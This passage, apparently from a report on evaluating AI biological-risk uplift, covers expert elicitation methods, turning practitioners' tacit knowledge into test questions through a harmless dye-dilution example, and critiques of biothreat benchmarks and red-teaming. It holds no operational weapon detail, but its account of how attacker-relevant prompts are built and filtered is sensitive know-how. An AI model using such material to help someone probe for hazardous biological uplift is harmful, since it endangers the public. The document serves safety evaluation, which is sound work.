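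"How likely is a beginner to get the dilutions wrong?" is too vague to answer. A better question is "Of 100 chemistry graduates who have never used a pipette, working alone from printed instructions for one afternoon, how many would get every dilution within 10% of the intended strength?" The evaluator can then ask the same question about similar graduates who can also use a particular AI model. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies wherever possible, because people interpret them more consistently than probabilities. They also advise asking at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to check the draft questions.

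Deciding which test score should cause concern is harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the scores of human experts as its threshold. On a test of finding errors in written laboratory procedures, experts scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1%. This threshold is convenient, but it doesn't show how many people a model with that score would help.

Experts can estimate how a model's score on a written test relates to how much it would help people in a practical exercise. Suppose that 60 of 100 students complete the dye exercise with the internet alone. The evaluator asks a panel of experts how many of the 100 would succeed if they also had a model that scored 60%, 80% or 95% on a written test about the exercise, and the panel's average answers are 62, 66 and 75. If the people responsible want to act once a model adds ten successes, for a total of 70,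 the warning score is about 87%, assuming a straight line between the last two answers.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Its developers created the protocol in response to Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and later tested it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12 people.

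The experts first meet the organisers, usually by teleconference, to go through the purpose and wording of the questions. They then investigate individually, and may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not each other. The organisers hold back their background material until after the first round, because experts tend to anchor on any figure they see, even an irrelevant one.

For each quantity, the expert gives four answers in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Starting with the extremes makes experts think of reasons why the value might be low or high before they give a best guess. For the probability of a single event, the organisers leave out the confidence question, since few people can say how sure they are of a probability.

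One expert's range may express 60% confidence and another's 90%, so the analyst converts them to a common level, often 80%:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level. Suppose a technician thinks that 20 of 100 students will spoil the dilutions, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence. The 80% range runs from 20 − 10 × 80/60 to 20 + 20 × 80/60, or about 7 to 47. The technician can change this range in the next round if it looks wrong. Research that Hemming and colleagues cite found that asking for a confidence level, which the analyst then converts, reduces overconfidence.

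The experts then see everyone's answers on a graph, under code names, and discuss them. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal where people have read the question differently. Nobody has to agree. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, and the analyst averages these second estimates.

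In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the group's average was 10.16. After a discussion, three people changed their answers, including the one who had given the extreme figure, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion helped, but the example also shows how far one person can move a simple average. Reporting the median as well is an easy precaution.

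A panel can answer 15 to 20 questions in a day when meeting in person. Answering 20 to 30 questions by email takes two to six weeks, after up to four months of preparation.

### Delphi, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's method

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, which RAND (2023) dates to its own work from the late 1940s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, sometimes over several rounds. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) says that organisers often use it to produce a consensus. Anonymity makes it easier for a technician to disagree with the head of the laboratory, but without a conversation people may move towards the middle simply because others are there. The method also doesn't always produce agreement. Opinions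 were quite diverse in a Delphi study of 59 experts on the bioweapons threat, described in Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*.

The Sheffield framework relies more on conversation. Experts make private judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one probability distribution, meant to represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. This leaves a useful record of the reasoning, but the method depends heavily on the facilitator because a confident speaker can sway the whole group. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares these methods for healthcare decisions and helps readers choose between them.

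Roger Cooke's Classical Model does not seek agreement among experts. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Those who do well on the seed questions get more weight. The seed questions let the analyst check the experts' performance. As *Expert Elicitation* points out, people usually have nothing to check expert judgement against, because they turn to it when data are missing.

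### Equal weights and weights that experts earn

With n experts who give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the equal-weight average is:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

To earn weights in Cooke's method, each expert gives three values for every seed question: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, over many questions the truth should fall in the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares, eₖ, with the observed shares, sₖ, over M seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula as:

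R = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / eₖ)

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least as large as R by chance. The analyst looks it up in a chi-squared table, using three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the four intervals contain one, four, four and one true values, in that order. An overconfident expert might have three true values below their range, two in each middle interval and three above, which scores about 0.002.

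An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so there is also an information score, K:

K = Σ eₖ ln(eₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the full range of plausible answers that each interval covers. Concentrated answers score higher, and the analyst averages the score over all the questions. The weight of expert i is then:

wᵢ = CᵢKᵢ / Σ CⱼKⱼ

The analyst usually sets a cutoff for the calibration score, C, and gives no weight to anyone below it. Suppose three technicians have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.002 and information scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. With a cutoff of 0.05, their weights are 0.64, 0.36 and 0, so the third technician doesn't affect the weighted average despite sounding the most certain.

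Overconfidence of this kind is common. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' judgements helps. Across 74 studies, only 6.7% of the combined judgements scored below 0.05, whether analysts used equal or earned weights.

The case for earned weights over equal ones is more modest. In 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, Hanea and Nane found that earned weights gave clearly better calibration in 51%, about the same in 41% and worse in 8%. They nearly always gave narrower ranges. The comparison is biased in favour of earned weights because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, but Hanea and Nane report that earned weights also did better in tests on fresh questions.

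How the analyst averages also matters. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging experts' whole probability distributions gave better predictions than an equal-weight average of their medians. The improvement was 29% with equal weights and 58% with earned weights. The usual IDEA method averages experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against this but keep it because participants understand it and it needs no assumptions about the shape of a distribution.

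In practice, good seed questions are hard to find. They should resemble the questions of interest and require judgement rather than memory. The best are about results that will arrive soon after the elicitation, such as this term's marks in another university's dye practical. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. They also warn that the commonly used method applies only to continuous quantities, so a question beginning "how many of 100 beginners" suits it far better than "will this event happen". An evaluator without 15 decent seed questions should probably weight the experts equally and publish each expert's answer under a code name.

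### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose a panel estimates that, of people teaching themselves the dye exercise, 80% would prepare the stock solution correctly, 50% of those would get the dilutions right, 60% of those would take good readings, and 70% of those would calculate the right answer. The share who would complete the exercise is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17 in 100.

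If a model raises the chance of success at the dilutions from 50% to 70%, the total rises to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.235. The uplift is 6.7 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The other three estimates cancel out of the ratio, so an evaluator who trusts the panel only on dilutions can use the ratio but not the difference.

The words "of those" in the estimates matter because they limit each estimate to the beginners who succeeded at the earlier steps. If the experts had estimated each step for all beginners, multiplying the estimates would be correct only if success at one step were independent of success at the next. Someone who is careful with the stock solution is probably careful with the dilutions too. The table below splits the beginners into two groups of equal size, with the same average at each step as before.

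| Group | Stock solution | Dilutions | Readings | Calculation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 58% |
| Careless | 65% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 2% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 30% |

The true success rate is 30%, almost twice the figure from multiplying the averages. The effect of the model's help now depends on which group benefits. If it adds 20 points to both groups' success at the dilutions, the total rises to 39%, a ratio of 1.28. If it helps only the careless group, raising their success from 20% to 60%, the average at that step is again 70%, but the total rises only to about 32%, a ratio of 1.08, because most of the people it helped go on to fail at another step.

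Retries also shrink the ratio. If the steps are independent and beginners can retry each one once, success without the model rises from 17% to 55%, and with the model from 24% to 67%. The ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.21, while the difference grows from 7 points to 12. If a question doesn't say how many attempts are allowed, experts could give either answer. Again, the gain depends on beginners noticing that a step has failed.

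The table can also represent two experts who disagree, one optimistic and one pessimistic. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 17%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first and then averaging the two results gives 30%. The second method is better if the evaluator thinks either expert could be right, because it keeps each expert's view of the whole task intact.

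Disagreement about even one step can change the conclusion. Suppose two experts agree on everything except how many people would succeed at the dilutions unaided. One expects 20% and the other 80%, but both think a model would raise success to 90%. Dividing the success rate with the model by the rate without it gives an uplift of 4.5 for the first expert and 1.1 for the second. Averaging their answers would hide that they disagree only about the unaided success rate, which is therefore what should be measured.

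### Two elicitation studies of biological risk

Del Castello and Willis (2025) applied elicitation to a related question in a RAND study, *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*. They asked experts to judge the current and near-future maturity of eight disruptive life-science technologies. They then used the answers to assess how the spread of these technologies could lower the barriers for non-state groups at different stages of developing a biological weapon. They aimed for a transparent method that other analysts could repeat as the technologies change.

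An advantage of this approach is that experts judge something they can observe, such as whether a technique works reliably outside the laboratory that invented it, instead of guessing what a terrorist would do. But a mature technology may still be hard for a beginner, so an evaluator would need separate estimates of how often people succeed with it. Del Castello and Willis recommend consulting a broader variety of experts.

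For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how it would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI models could do. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone.

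The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Estimates rose by similar amounts in several other scenarios. If AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a laboratory task of serious concern, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

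The participants also forecast when models would reach these levels. Most did not expect a model to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. Models could probably also perform strongly on long-form questions about biological risk, a second capability in the forecast. An evaluator who scheduled new safeguards by the panel's dates would have introduced them at least five years late.

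The experts gave 1.5% as the risk they would estimate if they learned that a model had passed the test by early 2026, so a model's passing doesn't show that the risk itself jumped to 1.5%. They would also infer from the result that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, so the increase can't all be the effect of one model's knowledge of virology. A later survey by the same institute also supports some caution, because after o3 had passed the test, a different panel put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the second panel was plainly not reasoning from the first one's 1.5%.

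Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to spell out the steps between a test result and a risk. His model has six parameters, including how many people have the relevant training, how many could do the laboratory work and how many would try. If a trial showed that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and AI also produced satisfactory attack plans, he estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges are wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the rise and from 0.15% to 13% after it.

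Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers and may have anchored on them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The model is still useful to an evaluator because a critic who rejects one parameter can change it and recalculate.

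### Estimating events that almost never happen

Many critics doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability for an event as rare as a large human-caused epidemic, since forecasters get almost no feedback. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic is 86% under the first estimate and 47% under the second, so 50 years without one would favour the first expert by less than two to one.

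Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single outcome could not have shown whether 50% was a good estimate. In a long-range forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives final medians of 0.25% for superforecasters and 1.22% for domain experts, nearly a fivefold gap, even though participants had been able to debate the question. The gap was only twofold for non-engineered pathogens, for which history offers more guidance.

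It is best to ask experts only about steps that somebody can observe. If one technician expects half of beginners to get the dilutions right and another expects 70%, watching 100 beginners will usually show who is closer. Once the results are known, the same questions can serve as seed questions for later panels, giving experts feedback they otherwise lack.

Parry, Williams and colleagues tested this idea in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices would complete three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The actual figures were much lower, at 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest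 off, at 30% and 40%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though they fit the weak link between credentials and accuracy found in other studies.

Together with the 2025 study, these results suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test but overestimated how much models would help people with laboratory work. Correcting for the first error by assuming that experts always underestimate AI would have made the second error worse.

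The panel could learn from its error because it had been wrong about something observable. In a follow-up three months later, 65 of the 77 participants, who now knew the trial's results and each other's forecasts, gave new estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved considerably closer together. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

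Even so, an evaluator cannot estimate outbreak risk from observable steps alone. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% in the first survey, not far from everyone else's 0.3%. Their skill at predicting novices' laboratory work therefore did little to resolve how often someone would try to cause an epidemic, or whether they would succeed outside the laboratory. An evaluator can ask practitioners about the laboratory steps and check their answers, then state the remaining quantities as assumptions, with a range for each, so that readers don't mistake them for findings.

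## Turning interview findings into test questions and tasks

An interview finding is a claim about people, for example that a beginner who gets low readings will measure the same samples again and believe the result, while a test question needs an answer that a person or model can get right or wrong. Turning a finding into a test question takes seven steps: stating the obstacle, identifying the type of knowledge, choosing a safe stand-in, choosing a format, writing an answer key or rubric, asking other experts to find fault with it, and trying it on novices and experts. The format comes fourth because a team that starts by deciding to write multiple-choice questions will tend to keep the findings that suit that format and lose the rest.

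### From a claimed obstacle to a safe stand-in

The technician's story about the two students and their badly mixed second tube is a better basis for a test question than "mixing is hard", which is too vague to test. Suppose the students were making five tubes of dye, each meant to be half as strong as the one before. Their readings should have been 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, but the last three were 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04, each a fifth too low.

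The evaluator can now write down the obstacle: "A chemistry graduate working alone who gets these readings will not realise that an early mistake has carried forward, and will measure the same tubes again." This obstacle is only the technician's guess, so the evaluator should doubt it first if beginners find the finished question easy.

The advice on mixing is weak tacit knowledge, so it suits a written question. The pattern in the readings is easier to show on a plot. If the obstacle had been an unsteady thumb on the pipette, a written question would have been unsuitable. Evaluators should keep a list of the findings they have no test for, because otherwise a high score will seem to cover everything the practitioners described.

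The dye exercise is harmless and needs no stand-in. A stand-in for a sensitive procedure should go wrong in the same way as the original, even if its subject is quite different. The evaluator can compare how long a mistake takes to show, how clear the sign is, how many explanations fit it, and whether repeating the last step helps or misleads. The mixing error would suit a procedure in which an early mistake spreads and a repeated measurement gives false reassurance, but it would be a poor match if failures took weeks to appear, since a student can plot five readings in minutes. A practitioner who knows the sensitive work can confirm the match confidentially, and the test's records need only note that they did.

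### One finding in four formats

| Format | What the evaluator provides | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A description of the pattern and four possible next steps | Whether anyone would think of the right step without seeing it listed |
| Long answer | The five readings, with a request for the likely cause and a remedy | Whether a beginner would notice the problem and report the right details |
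| Image-based troubleshooting | A photograph of the second tube, darker at the bottom, beside a plot of the readings | Whether the person would have looked at that tube |
| Hands-on task | Dye, tubes, a pipette, the instrument and an unknown sample | Cheap repetition and, often, the reason why someone succeeded |

The multiple-choice version might list four steps: measure all five samples again, reset the instrument to zero, mix the second tube and remake the last three, or add dye to the last three. The best wrong options are mistakes that practitioners have seen people make. A program can mark thousands of answers in this format, but guessing inflates the scores. With four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average.

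A more serious loss is that the question states that three readings are low by the same proportion, when noticing this was most of the technician's work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* criticises multiple-choice tests because people who want to cause harm face open-ended problems, with no list of options. It also cites studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the WMDP questions correctly while a range of models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to current risk, but it does show that a model can score respectably without giving people significant practical help.

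A long-answer question makes the model produce the explanation itself. However, the model can list nine possible causes that include the right one, which is little use to a student with only one afternoon. The evaluator can avoid rewarding such lists by grading only the first two causes.

Photographs are realistic, since a student can easily send one to a model. But in the test, someone has already chosen to photograph the second tube, and did so before the dye spread out. A still picture also leaves out movement, and a practised person may spot poor mixing from how streaks of colour drift when the tube tips.

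The hands-on version doesn't hint at the fault if it arises naturally, but then few participants will make the mistake. If one beginner in five mixes badly, 40 beginners will produce about eight cases, too few to compare people who have a model with people who don't. The evaluator could instead give all 40 a badly mixed tube, which would test whether they can find the fault but not whether they would have caused it. Someone who turns every tube over out of habit may also succeed without knowing why it matters.

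Evaluators have the resources to run the first three formats on every new model. The hands-on version is more useful as an occasional check on whether high scores in the other three still correspond to better results in the lab.

### Writing the rubric and letting others attack it

A first rubric for the long answer might award ten points:

- 2 for placing the mistake between the second and third tubes
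- 2 for explaining that an equal proportional error suggests a mistake carried forward
- 2 for naming poor mixing as the likely cause
- 3 for telling the students to mix the second tube and remake the last three
- 1 for warning that measuring the same tubes again will not help

The flaw in this rubric is that an answer with excellent reasoning but no remedy would earn seven points and leave the students stuck. The evaluator could require the remedy for a pass and use the other points to compare answers that include it. LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks for language models, has a rubric for each task that divides the expected answer into specific claims, calculations and decisions. Liu, Ho and colleagues, who introduced it, argue that most biology tests consist of narrow factual questions, while real research is often ambiguous and requires several judgement calls. A rubric can give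 credit for those calls, provided the experts agree on which were sound.

The reviewers should be people who did not help write the question. Each answers it without the key, then reads the key and tries to defend a different answer. Suppose three technicians review the dye question:

- The first points out that the students might have drawn up too little liquid for the third tube and filled it to the line with water. This would give exactly the same readings, so the question about the cause has two right answers. The remedy is similar in both cases, so the evaluator decides to accept either cause and give more weight to the remedy.
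- The second asks how much liquid the students took. If they removed half the tube and it was a fifth too weak, the half left behind is a fifth too strong, and remaking the samples from it would replace low readings with high ones. The evaluator adds the volumes to the question and accepts remaking the second tube as well.
- The third would throw everything away and start again. This also works, so the question now specifies the quickest reliable remedy.

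OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports that the benchmark's tasks went through at least two rounds of expert review. Reviewers had to reach either a verifiable answer or a strong consensus, with at least 90% agreement in the relevant field. With five reviewers, all of them would have to agree. This standard is sensible for questions about established science, but it could exclude a correct answer that only one of the five has had reason to learn.

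The last step is to pilot the question. Suppose 20 novices with internet access and 10 practitioners try it. If 30% of the novices and 90% of the practitioners get it right, it probably tests knowledge that comes from experience. If 85% of the novices get it right, the obstacle may be less serious than the technician thought, or the wording may give the answer away. If only 40% of the practitioners get it right, the answer key may be wrong or may reflect one laboratory's habits. Asking a few people to explain their answers usually shows which explanation is correct.

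Pilot results should not also be used as the expert baseline. If an evaluator writes 100 questions and keeps the 50 on which the ten practitioners in the pilot did best, some of those questions will have been kept because the ten were lucky, and new participants would score lower on the same set.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, built a test from an analysis of the whole threat. They set out to write prompts whose answers would help an attacker and would be hard to find with ordinary search tools. Their pilot covers only bacteria and divides the threat into five levels, shown here with counterparts from the dye exercise.

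| Level | Meaning | Counterpart in the dye exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity | Preparing the samples |
| Element | A part of that area | Making the dilutions |
| Task | A specific activity | Checking each dilution before making the next |
| Query | Something a person might ask in order to complete the task | How can a student tell that a dilution is wrong? |
| Prompt | The exact words given to a model | "My last three readings are all a fifth too low. What should I do?" |

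The researchers drafted the categories and elements, and ten biosecurity experts corrected them. The experts had worked for organisations such as the FBI, the White House science office and Johns Hopkins University. The final version has nine categories and 27 elements. The team calls it a schema rather than a chain because an attacker might return to earlier stages or take a different route.

The same ten experts then listed the tasks in each element, starting with the elements they knew best. They left out tasks that were common to other kinds of attack or likely to change within about five years. For each task, they recorded whether it was essential or only helpful, whether it applied in every situation, whether it was technical or operational, and how much an AI model might help with it. After removing duplicates, the team had 117 tasks.

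Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology, such as graduate students, wrote the 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. The second group was meant to imitate attackers without scientific training. At least three people, including one expert, worked on each task. Five people, including two experts, worked on each task where the experts had expected AI to help most.

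The researchers discarded queries that were impossible to understand or easy to answer without AI, merged those that meant the same thing, and reworded others. They also set aside questions about terrorism in general and some that were specific enough to use later as prompts. This left 1,361 queries, fewer than half the original number.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they produced more than 7,000 candidate prompts using a web-based process, red-teaming and existing test sets. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, checking whether each prompt could reveal uplift, and controlling for quality. A prompt could qualify for any of four reasons: the information might not be on the web, simple searches would not be enough without further analysis, finding everything might take hours,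 or an ordinary search had given a wrong answer.

These filters address a weakness of many question sets, which give a model credit for repeating what a search engine would have found. But the framework compares a model only with other sources of information, and no one in the study tried to use the answers, so the study was not an uplift trial.

The prompts have no answer key. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 experts rated one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, the danger of making them public, and the likelihood that a user would accept them. At the stricter of the study's two thresholds, 88% of the answers were accurate enough to cause concern, but 42% were complete enough, 18% were dangerous enough, and 10% met all three conditions. Measuring accuracy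 alone would have made this model look far more worrying.

Some of the pilot's summary figures need checking before anyone reuses them. The pilot reports that 48% of answers overall were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, but the breakdown under the same heading gives at least 76% for every category. Both can't be right if they use the same definition. The printed formula for the combined risk score multiplies a danger term by an accuracy-and-completeness term, which could produce scores in the thousands, yet the thresholds are 55 and 70. Adding the two terms instead would give a maximum of 100 before adjustments and roughly match the reported average of 33.

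In the pilot, Ackerman and colleagues also object to safe stand-ins. They argue that a model may have learned different things about a notorious pathogen than about a harmless substitute, because the published material on each differs. The model's ability with the pathogen could therefore be higher or lower than the substitute suggests. This is a good reason not to infer too much from stand-ins, but it does not justify putting dangerous material into ordinary tests. The team considers the risk lower for its own tasks because they come without correct answers, and it shares the full list only with vetted users.

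*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a different way to assess AI systems that do biological research, credits the framework with moving towards more realistic threats. It criticises the framework for still being organised mainly around tasks, with no explicit scale for how serious a response is as misuse escalates and no model of a misuse attempt from start to finish. The last criticism is only partly fair, because the nine categories run from the decision to seek a weapon to its use. But the pilot scored each answer separately, so the results don't show whether someone who got help with one task could go on to the next.

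Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. As far as they know, none of the participants had ever planned a biological attack, and a real attacker might think of something the participants did not. The framework also leaves out automated laboratories and specialised biological design tools. The team recommends combining the framework with red-teaming.

The schema has another omission that matters more for tacit knowledge. It includes the acquisition of knowledge and expertise but lists no separate tasks for it, perhaps because every other task involves knowledge. An evaluator who wants to know which skills take longest to learn would still have to interview practitioners about what went wrong in their own work.

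### The questions from OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific

OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific drew on practical experience to create a set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and the troubleshooting questions are meant for people who have tried the protocol.

In the dye exercise, a question of the first type might be about which model of instrument reads low on cold mornings. Nobody has published this, but people who run teaching laboratories mention it to each other. A question of the second type might be about what happens after a single swirl of the tube. The types overlap, because anyone who has tried a protocol can tell a colleague what happened. The distinction still helps in choosing who writes the questions, since a well-connected professor could write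 the first type, but the second requires someone who has done the work.

OpenAI compared models with two human baselines on this set, the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63% and the experts' consensus score of 80%. The system card for o1, a 2024 model, describes a multiple-choice set with the same consensus score and a median expert score of 57%. Every model in that comparison beat the median expert and none beat the consensus, but current models are much stronger.

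A model that scores 70% has done better than most individual specialists, so it might be a better adviser on such questions than a typical specialist. But a user could still learn more by consulting the whole group. The gap between the individual baseline of 63% and the group baseline of 80% suggests that different experts know different answers.

The 20% that the consensus got wrong is harder to interpret. Some of those answers may be real discoveries that only the question's author had made, which the set was meant to capture. Others may be mistakes in the key, or habits of one laboratory that the author took for facts. A vote among experts can't separate these possibilities, so the evaluator would have to ask the author for evidence such as a notebook entry, or have someone repeat the step if it is harmless. The more obscure the knowledge, the fewer people can check it, so questions about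 rare experience need better evidence than another expert's opinion.

The o1 card also describes 50 open-ended questions that Gryphon Scientific obtained from virologists and molecular biologists, who described problems they had solved in their own careers and the steps they had taken. Like the critical decision method, this approach starts from real events. It should also produce more realistic questions than asking experts to invent difficult ones, because an invented problem includes only the complications its author thinks of.

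### Tasks for AI agents

*ABC-Bench* (2026) uses agent tasks in biology because factual questions give limited insight into whether a model can do something complex. It follows the example of SWE-Bench, in which models fix real bugs in public software. Earlier biology tests had models interpret figures and find errors in protocols, as in LAB-Bench, or analyse existing data. The tasks in *ABC-Bench* are part of engineering and manipulating biological material, and the agent has to generate biological data as well as analyse it.

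The dye exercise can show the difference between analyzing results and producing something new. In an analysis task, the evaluator gives the agent readings from 30 pairs of students and asks which pairs made a mistake, and where. In a production task, the agent writes instructions for a pipetting robot to make the five dilutions, and the evaluator runs them in a simulator to check whether every tube is within 5% of its intended strength. Instructions that read well will still fail if they use up all the water by the fourth tube.

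Tasks in a simulator can test weak tacit knowledge without revealing it. The evaluator can program the simulator so that a tube stays badly mixed unless the agent's instructions include a mixing step, without mentioning mixing in the task. An agent that includes the step has applied the knowledge unprompted, which a multiple-choice answer cannot show. But the simulator contains only the failures that practitioners have described and someone has programmed, and the agent may handle them in ways that would not work at a real bench.

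The test should also limit the number of attempts. An agent with instant feedback could run 100 versions in an hour and find the mixing step by trial and error, while a person might need an afternoon for each. If the threat model allows three attempts, the main result should be based on three. The evaluator can report a second score with more attempts to show how much they help. Recording how far the agent got when it failed is also useful, since a pass/fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that prepares four tubes correctly from one that can't start.

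### What happens when tacit knowledge becomes a question

All the written formats test stated knowledge, which is a difficulty when the question came from tacit knowledge. Before the interview, the technician knew what three equally low readings meant but had never explained it, and the evaluator had to put that knowledge into words to write the question. A model that answers correctly has shown that it can produce those words, perhaps because someone else had published them or because it worked them out from the arithmetic of dilution.

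Turning the problem into a written question also removes part of the skill being tested. The technician had to notice that something was wrong, decide that the sizes of the errors mattered, and ask how the students had mixed the tube. A typical question supplies the first two steps and sometimes the third. Making the question harder by asking for a more obscure fact does not solve this, because the model still doesn't have to notice anything.

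Written tests also have a selection effect, because they can include only what experts managed to put into words. Suppose interviews reveal 40 obstacles and the evaluator can turn 28 into written questions. A perfect score on those 28 provides no information about how the model would handle the other 12, which may include the ones that stop most beginners.

This objection is strongest when someone treats a model's score as evidence of what its users can do. It is weaker when the test is meant to measure how well the model advises, since advice is given in words. A student who reads "turn the capped tube over ten times" benefits from the technician's experience without having had it. Brent and McKelvey's argument relies on cases like this and seems right for weak tacit knowledge, so testing whether the model can give such advice is relevant to uplift.

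How much the advice helps also depends on the user. Suppose that, among beginners whose dilutions have gone wrong, 60% notice, 70% of those describe the problem well enough, the model gives good advice in 90% of those cases, and 80% of the people who get good advice carry it out properly. Then about 30% recover (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8). A written test measures only how often the model gives good advice. With an earlier model that gave good advice half the time, about 17% would have recovered, so the improvement matters. But a model that always gave good advice would raise the share only to about 34%, unless it also helped people notice the problem, describe it or carry out the advice.

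A model could do that by asking good questions. If it raised the share of adequate descriptions from 70% to 95%, about 41% of the beginners would recover, a larger gain than from perfect advice. A standard question set would miss this ability because each question already contains the details the model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies dynamic interaction between human experts and the model as a key element of red-teaming, and an evaluator can include some of that interaction in an ordinary test.

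In such a test, an examiner plays the student and begins with "My plot looks wrong." The examiner has a sheet of facts and reveals each one only when the model asks about it. The model has to ask for the readings, see the pattern, and find out how the student mixed the second tube. The evaluator scores the final advice and counts the questions the model asked. This comes closer to what the technician did, but the examiner knows that the student swirled the tube only once, while a real student might sincerely reply that they had mixed it well.

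## Using experts as baselines and graders

A model's score of 55% on a set of laboratory questions could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how well experts do on the same questions. Experts' own scores and the grades they give to long answers and plans both need careful interpretation.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical troubleshooting. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from problems in their own laboratory work. They had an average of almost six years of graduate-level research experience, and each had at least one. Other experts reviewed and edited every question double-blind. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The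 test omits a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

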